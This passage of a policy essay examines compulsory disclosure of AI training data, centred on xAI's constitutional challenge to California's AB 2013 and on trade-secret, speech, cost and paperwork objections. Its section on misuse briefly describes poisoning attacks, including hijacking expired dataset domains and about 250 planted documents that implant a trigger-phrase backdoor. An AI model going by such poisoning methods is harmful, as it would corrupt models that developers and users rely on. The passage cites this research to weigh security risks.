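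The companies in these cases were also open to outside pressure. Shoppers could buy another brand of biscuit, and Atlanta's banks depended on local customers and on regulators' approval. Customers of AI companies have less choice. Most large developers train on as much of the web as they can get, as Shen and colleagues observe, so someone who objects to this has few capable models to switch to. Business customers may have more influence. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers may ask about data before approving a contract. But the Index includes only a handful of such companies, so this could be a coincidence.

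The companies could also fix the problem at a price they were willing to pay. Food makers could switch to other fats, and Microsoft could retrain a fairly small program on more varied faces. But a developer that has trained its main model on pirated books cannot easily remove them. It could retrain from scratch at great expense, or describe its data more vaguely. Disclosure is more likely to affect what the developer collects for its next model, if the rule takes effect before collection begins.

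Finally, outsiders could check the facts without relying on the company's word. Government scientists tested blood, and Raji and Buolamwini ran the programs themselves. Mortgage lenders supplied their own data, but they did so under a federal law and to regulators who could examine their books. Outsiders can check disclosures about performance much more easily than disclosures about training data. If a developer publishes its model's error rates in English and Polish, a university can test the model in both languages and publish its own figures for comparison.

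## The arguments for and against compulsory disclosure

Bad publicity from two researchers' findings led IBM, Microsoft and Face++ to improve their gender classification programs, even though no law had required the companies to publish their error rates. Advocates of compulsory disclosure therefore have to explain why developers wouldn't disclose enough voluntarily.

### The case for compulsion

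Much of the harm from AI falls on people who lack the information that developers hold. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by training on pirated books, and 500,000 authors each lose $50 in sales. Together the authors lose $25 million, but none of that appears in the developer's accounts, and authors who don't know about the training can't complain. Customers can lose out too. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers warned the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and benchmark contamination. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief in the same case, and its announcement quoted a statement that transparency is "a prerequisite for accountability".

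In theory, competition can lead AI developers to publish performance figures even if no law requires it. Imagine five developers whose models make serious mistakes in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of answers. If none of them publishes its rate, customers assume that each has the average, 3%. The two best developers therefore gain by publishing theirs. Customers then assume that the remaining three average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes as well. The developer at 4% then has the same reason to publish, and only the worst gains by withholding its rate.

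Voluntary disclosure works only if publishing costs little and customers assume that companies which disclose nothing have something to hide. The economist Alan Mathios tested this on American salad dressings, which did not have to carry nutrition labels until 1994. Before then, all the low-fat dressings he studied carried a label voluntarily and most of the fattier ones did not, much as the theory predicts. But when labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market. Some shoppers had evidently not realized that a missing label suggested a high fat content.

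Silence about training data is even harder to interpret, because a developer may be hiding pirated books or protecting a clever choice of sources. Many of the people affected, such as authors, are not customers, so the developer loses no sales when they assume it has done something wrong.

Competition has led developers to disclose less about their training data. In 2020 OpenAI published the mix of data behind GPT-3, including the 3% from Wikipedia, although it identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it declined to say how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, from February 2023, named Books3 as a source, and authors relied on that paper when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available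 sources. Meta had probably drafted that description before the suit, but other developers' lawyers could see that naming Books3 had led to a lawsuit.

A rule that binds every developer could remove some of this penalty for candour. Suppose a developer that publishes a summary loses 3 points, gives its one rival information worth 2 points, and earns each company 2 points by raising public trust in AI. A developer that publishes alone ends up at −1 and its silent rival at 4. If both publish, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 0. Both do better if both publish than if neither does, but each gains by staying silent, whatever the other does. A law requiring both to publish would move each from 0 to 3.

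The numbers are invented, and real companies differ more from one another. A developer with unusually good data reveals more than it learns from its rivals' summaries, so it may be worse off under a rule that applies to everyone. The rule also doesn't remove legal liability. If five developers all have to disclose that they used Books3, authors whose books are in it can sue all five.

### Trade secrets and *xAI v. Bonta*

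xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, believes it would lose. The company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. It claimed that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

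xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives an example of how a list of sources could help a rival. Any developer that wants a model to know the law will collect judgments from court websites. One of them may also use Justia, a free legal website that the others have overlooked. If it has to name Justia, its competitors can copy the same pages and the advantage is gone. xAI argues that the size of its datasets and the way it cleans them would give similar clues, and that it guards all this with confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see which data.

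The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people. The complaint is understandable but legally weak. American courts accept that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so xAI could have a trade secret in how it uses websites it doesn't own.

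*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) offers a better reply. Secrecy is easier to claim for exact instructions than for a general description, and AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary". If xAI has invented a clever rule for filtering data, it can disclose that it filters data without revealing the rule. Similarly, it could write "public legal websites" without naming Justia. But Justia's owners would learn very little from that, and rights holders who want named sources are asking for the detail xAI has the best grounds to protect.

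The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose some of it and use it to assess rivals' products. The Court held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because federal law at the time guaranteed the confidentiality of such secrets. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data submitted before or after that period, and therefore no reasonable expectation of secrecy. The Court declined to block the law because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

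xAI's bolder claim is that AB 2013 is a taking "per se", as if the state had seized a piece of land. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to their farms, because owners have a right to keep others out. xAI reasons that a secret consists of nothing except the power to keep others out, so compulsory publication destroys all of it. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade secret case with this argument. The state can also answer that disclosure is a condition of selling AI in California, and that a developer can choose not to sell there. That answer is weaker for models already on the market when the law passed.

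The more conventional claim is that the law is a "regulatory taking", meaning it restricts the property so heavily that the owner deserves compensation. Courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute about building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

| Factor | xAI's argument | Hattingh's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | Rivals would acquire the sources they lack and copy xAI's methods | A high-level summary probably gives them little to copy |
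| Character of the government's action | The law hands secrets to competitors and tells consumers nothing useful | Sources and dates can help people spot a model's biases, gaps and legal problems |
| Reasonable expectations | xAI began work in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill | AI regulation was in its infancy, and California already requires disclosure about products from cookware to pesticides |

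One way to test the third factor is to compare dates, as in Monsanto. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013. It released Grok-2 in August 2024 while the bill was pending, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025 after the governor had signed it. xAI can fairly say that it didn't expect the rule when it built Grok-1, but it can hardly say so about Grok-4, except for data it had collected earlier. Sokhansanj likewise thinks the law's reach back to 2022 strengthens the takings claim.

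xAI also relies on a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarettes. Tobacco companies had to give the state each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and the state could publish them. The comparison helps xAI less than it might seem, because such a list is close to a recipe, whereas AB 2013 doesn't ask in what proportions a developer mixed its data. It would be more of a threat to a law that did.

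Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI argued that differences between datasets matter but did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It also acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

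A company would lose a secret by proving it in public, but American courts routinely let parties file such evidence under seal, so the risk of exposure is a poor excuse for vagueness. xAI may still produce better evidence. It will also have to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their summaries without apparent difficulty, as Sokhansanj points out, and why xAI itself could select a size range and list types of text for Grok 4.5 on the European form.

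### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and companies have both rights. xAI cites a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of the money reached charity, even though this was a plain fact that many donors would want to know. xAI argues that courts should be just as suspicious of a law requiring it to describe its training data.

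Its chance of winning depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain the differences in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. The second and third tests are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Usually, when a law dictates the content of speech | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
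| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

Laws are much more likely to survive review under *Zauderer*, which they usually pass, than strict scrutiny, which they rarely do. Until recently, American courts tended to apply *Zauderer* to ordinary factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion, because abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that other subjects are controversial. Courts have struck down compulsory warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

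xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that California favours some viewpoints by exempting models used only for security, aircraft or national defence, and that the law's real aim is to root out data the state considers biased. It also argued that the law would fail an easier test. Consumers care how well a model works, and xAI already publishes test results in its model cards. A list of datasets would mean little to them, and AB 2013 demands one even for old models that hardly anyone uses.

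The point about old models seems fair. The rest leaves out how the two kinds of information depend on each other. A customer reading a model card can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or contamination without knowing something about the training data. Hattingh adds that information about sources helps outsiders assess whether someone could have planted harmful material in the data. Journalists and researchers can also interpret a summary for people who lack the expertise.

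Judge Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since the summaries it requires help people compare products. In PPC Land's paraphrase, he thought it "strained credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. The passage about bias that xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator, and the law doesn't ask developers to report on bias.

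But the judge declined to use *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He chose *Central Hudson*, under which California may have to show that it required no more disclosure than it needed, and he found it too early to decide whether the state had done so. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires but means the state could still lose.

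xAI's third claim was that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. The company complained that it couldn't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, whether a "dataset" means one website or the whole public internet, or what a summary must include beyond the topics in the law's non-exhaustive list. Judge Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without trouble, and that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He considered the claim premature.

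Many developers probably still sympathise with it, because the law doesn't make clear whether a summary as short as OpenAI's is enough. California could fix the vagueness with a template like the European one, but a template that required more detail would strengthen the trade secrets claim.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief in May 2026 it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its main complaint. California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as a reason for the law, which is not a sufficient interest, and the judge had refused the injunction because the state might someday come up with something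 better. If strict or intermediate scrutiny applies, this is a serious point, because the state has to justify the law.

California replied in July that the summaries help consumers choose between products, and called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It added that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Popular AI reports that xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

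When the court heard the two sides on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI (2026) had raised the same point in another case, telling the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has "no limiting principle". If a state can require disclosure of any fact that might interest a customer, it could presumably make a developer publish its suppliers' prices.

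Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than judgements, and to tie those facts to how people evaluate or use it. This is advice on drafting laws that can survive legal challenge, and no court has adopted it as a rule. Under this approach, a requirement to disclose data sources would be easier to defend than a requirement to say whether the data is biased.

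The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. The judges are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused his part of the case in the meantime, and AB 2013 stays in force.

A broad ruling for xAI could affect laws on more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though opponents of the suit think xAI will probably lose. Those two laws are safer than AB 2013 from trade secret challenges because they let developers redact trade secrets. They may be more vulnerable on free-speech grounds, because they require developers to assess catastrophic risks, which involves judgement. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. But a court may find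 the state's interest in preventing mass deaths easier to accept than its interest in informing consumers.

Even an unsuccessful suit can delay a law or make its future uncertain. Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to guess which laws will last.

### Cost to small developers

A disclosure law could protect the large developers its supporters want to restrain, because complying would be harder for small ones. A three-person start-up may have to stop other work to write the required summaries, while a large company can hire people to write them. If a summary takes $20,000 of staff time, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 million model but 40% to the cost of a $50,000 fine-tuning project.

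The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes California's AB 412, which would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works in their training data. When the bill stalled in 2025, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, arguing that the bill threatened small developers. After legislators took it up again in 2026, Mullin objected in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that it demands information that often doesn't exist.

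Mullin's argument is strong for material from the web. Copyright registration is optional in the United States, and a web page usually doesn't show whether its author registered it. The Copyright Office's catalogue lists titles and owners, but a developer can't search it with a paragraph of text to find out who owns it. Even Meta, with far more money than a start-up, was unsure whether it could identify one publisher's works in its own datasets.

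The four small developers that filled in the European template early, including Hugging Face and Poland's SpeakLeash, show that small developers can afford to publish a summary. They described their sources but did not list every work, so their example doesn't answer the EFF's objection. It does show that the cost objection is much stronger against some disclosure laws than against others. Apertus had public support, so it is an imperfect example of a small developer.

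The cost of disclosure depends largely on who has to identify the works in the training data. Searching for a picture that an illustrator supplies is much easier than finding out who owns each of millions of files. Lawmakers can reduce the cost further by exempting very small projects, or by requiring a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to disclose only the data it added.

### Misuse of detailed information

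A detailed list of sources could help someone sabotage a model. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that some of the domains in image datasets published as lists of web links had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the original pictures. They estimated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

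An attacker may need to plant relatively few documents in the training data to corrupt a language model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The attack worked on models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is a mild fault, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to induce.

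These findings support caution about publishing complete lists of links, but they are a much weaker argument against publishing a summary. An attacker can already guess that a developer crawls Wikipedia, and a list published after training comes too late to help an attacker affect that model, though it may help with the next one. The sites most vulnerable to a cheap takeover are probably small and neglected, while the European template covers the largest. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from warning a developer that a source has changed hands, because they don't know which sources it uses.

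The objection is stronger for some safety tests. It is useful for the public to know that a model gave useful advice on making a weapon, but publishing the exact prompts would help criminals get the same advice. A developer can publish the failure rate and give the prompts only to people who need to check it. SB 53 allows this sort of redaction.

### Why a developer may prefer the fine

A developer that names a pirated library among its training data gives authors evidence to use against the developer. American companies cannot refuse to disclose by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, because only individuals have it. They can, however, write a vague disclosure and risk having it found inadequate.

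The choice is partly arithmetic. Let *L* be what a developer would lose in a successful copyright suit. Let *p*₁ be the chance of losing that much if it discloses, and *p*₀ the chance if it stays silent. If the state has a chance *q* of punishing silence with a fine *F*, then disclosure is cheaper only when

*qF* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*

If *L* is $1.5 billion, the amount of the Anthropic settlement, and disclosure raises the chance of losing it from 20% to 50%, disclosure costs the developer $450 million on average. A single $2,500 penalty under California law is negligible by comparison. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That would make disclosure the less expensive choice only if the developer thought the regulator had more than a 75% chance of catching the omission and imposing the full amount.

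Real executives also worry about their reputations and about lying to a regulator, so this overstates the temptation. But it suggests that a modest increase in fines won't do much. Lawmakers could instead make disclosure less damaging to companies or make silence more damaging.

A safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions, would reduce the legal risk of disclosing. American pilots have had one since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a system run by NASA usually escapes a penalty. The government gives up its own penalty in return for learning about a danger, and injured people keep any claims they have.

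Such protection is harder to justify for copyright. If a court could not consider what a developer disclosed, authors would learn that it had used their books but could do little about it. A fairer version would limit damages instead. For example, if a developer that fully disclosed its sources owed $100 for each of 500,000 works, it would pay a certain $50 million. If it stayed silent and had a 20% chance of losing $1.5 billion, it would pay $300 million on average. The developer would have good reason to disclose, and the authors would be paid without having to prove anything.

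This could also encourage the next developer to use copyrighted work without permission and pay later. If a licence would have cost $100 and the later payment is also $100, the developer loses nothing by not asking. The payment would have to be well above the price of a licence, and a developer that knowingly used pirate libraries probably shouldn't qualify. California couldn't set this up alone, since copyright is federal law.

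The other approach is to presume that a developer used a work when it can't or won't produce records. The TRAIN Act in the US Senate would let courts do this when a developer defies a subpoena. In the formula, the presumption raises *p*₀ towards *p*₁. If withholding records is as risky in court as admitting use, even a small fine makes disclosure the cheaper choice. The presumption also gives developers a reason to keep good records, because they are the best way to rebut a false claim.

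If applied too widely, a presumption that developers without records used an author's work would make them pay for works they never used. If 1,000 authors asked about their books and such a developer had used 100, it would wrongly owe money to the other 900 authors. Courts could reduce this error by first requiring an author to show that use was plausible, for instance because the developer's crawler had visited the site where her work appeared. It would also be unfair to apply the presumption to a model from 2021 merely because its developer lacks records that no law required it to keep. Even where the presumption applied, the developer could still argue that its use was fair.

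The presumption seems a better first step than the safe harbour. It burdens an honest developer with good records very little, whereas a safe harbour requires legislators to decide what authors should give up.

### Paperwork instead of safety

Staff who write reports for regulators have less time to test models, and they may start to treat a finished report as proof that a model is safe. Something like this happened in the Royal Air Force. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people aboard died. The aircraft had a "safety case", a long document meant to identify its dangers and show that they were under control. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was based on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and it missed the danger that probably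 caused the fire.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a safety framework, especially since SB 53 lets it write its own limits. The Nimrod safety case failed because nobody seriously expected it to change a decision. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who knew the aircraft.

As a rough guide, a document is useful if it can change a decision. A test log can, and engineers need it anyway, so keeping it for a regulator adds little work. Rewriting the same facts for regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany adds a lot of work and probably doesn't improve safety. Regulators could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's forms. The paperwork burden is therefore a good reason to limit what developers must write, but not to exempt them altogether.

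### Disclosure in confidence

Many of these objections are to publishing the information. A developer could instead give it only to a regulator or an auditor who must keep it secret. Hattingh, who mostly sides with California, concedes that this might serve some of the public's interest.

| Objection | Does confidentiality answer it? |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Mostly, if the recipient can keep a secret |
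| Compelled speech | Partly, since the developer doesn't have to address the public |
| Cost | No, and regulators usually want a longer document |
| Misuse | Mostly, though the regulator's files become a target for thieves |
| Lawsuits | Only if authors can't obtain the file for use in court |
| Paperwork | No |

It is uncertain whether the free speech objection to compulsory disclosure would succeed. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government, and thought only the first kind would normally face strict scrutiny. But the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to a law that required social media companies to report to the state on how they handle subjects such as hate speech.

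Confidential disclosure to a regulator does least for the aims that depend on many people seeing the information. An illustrator still can't look for her work in the training data, a hospital can't compare two models' data, and a journalist can't investigate the records as Bill Dedman did Atlanta's mortgage records. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about their AI systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. Confidential disclosure would extend access only to the regulator.

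The public also has to trust the regulator to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and did too little. Depositors couldn't press them to do more, because such warnings are secret. Publishing them might have caused a run on the bank sooner, but this particular reason for secrecy doesn't apply to AI, because language models don't hold deposits that people could withdraw.

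A law can require both a public summary and a confidential file, as the EU's does. It could also have the regulator search a developer's data on behalf of illustrators and authors. They would have to trust the search, but they would learn whether the data includes their work, which they can't learn from California's summaries or the EU's.

Lawmakers could also delay publication. A list of sources is most valuable to rivals while the model is new, and much less valuable three years later, when they have collected other data and the developer has replaced the model. An author would not necessarily lose her claim because of the delay. Most American courts let her sue within three years of when she discovered the copying or should have discovered it, and she might have had no way to discover it before the list came out.
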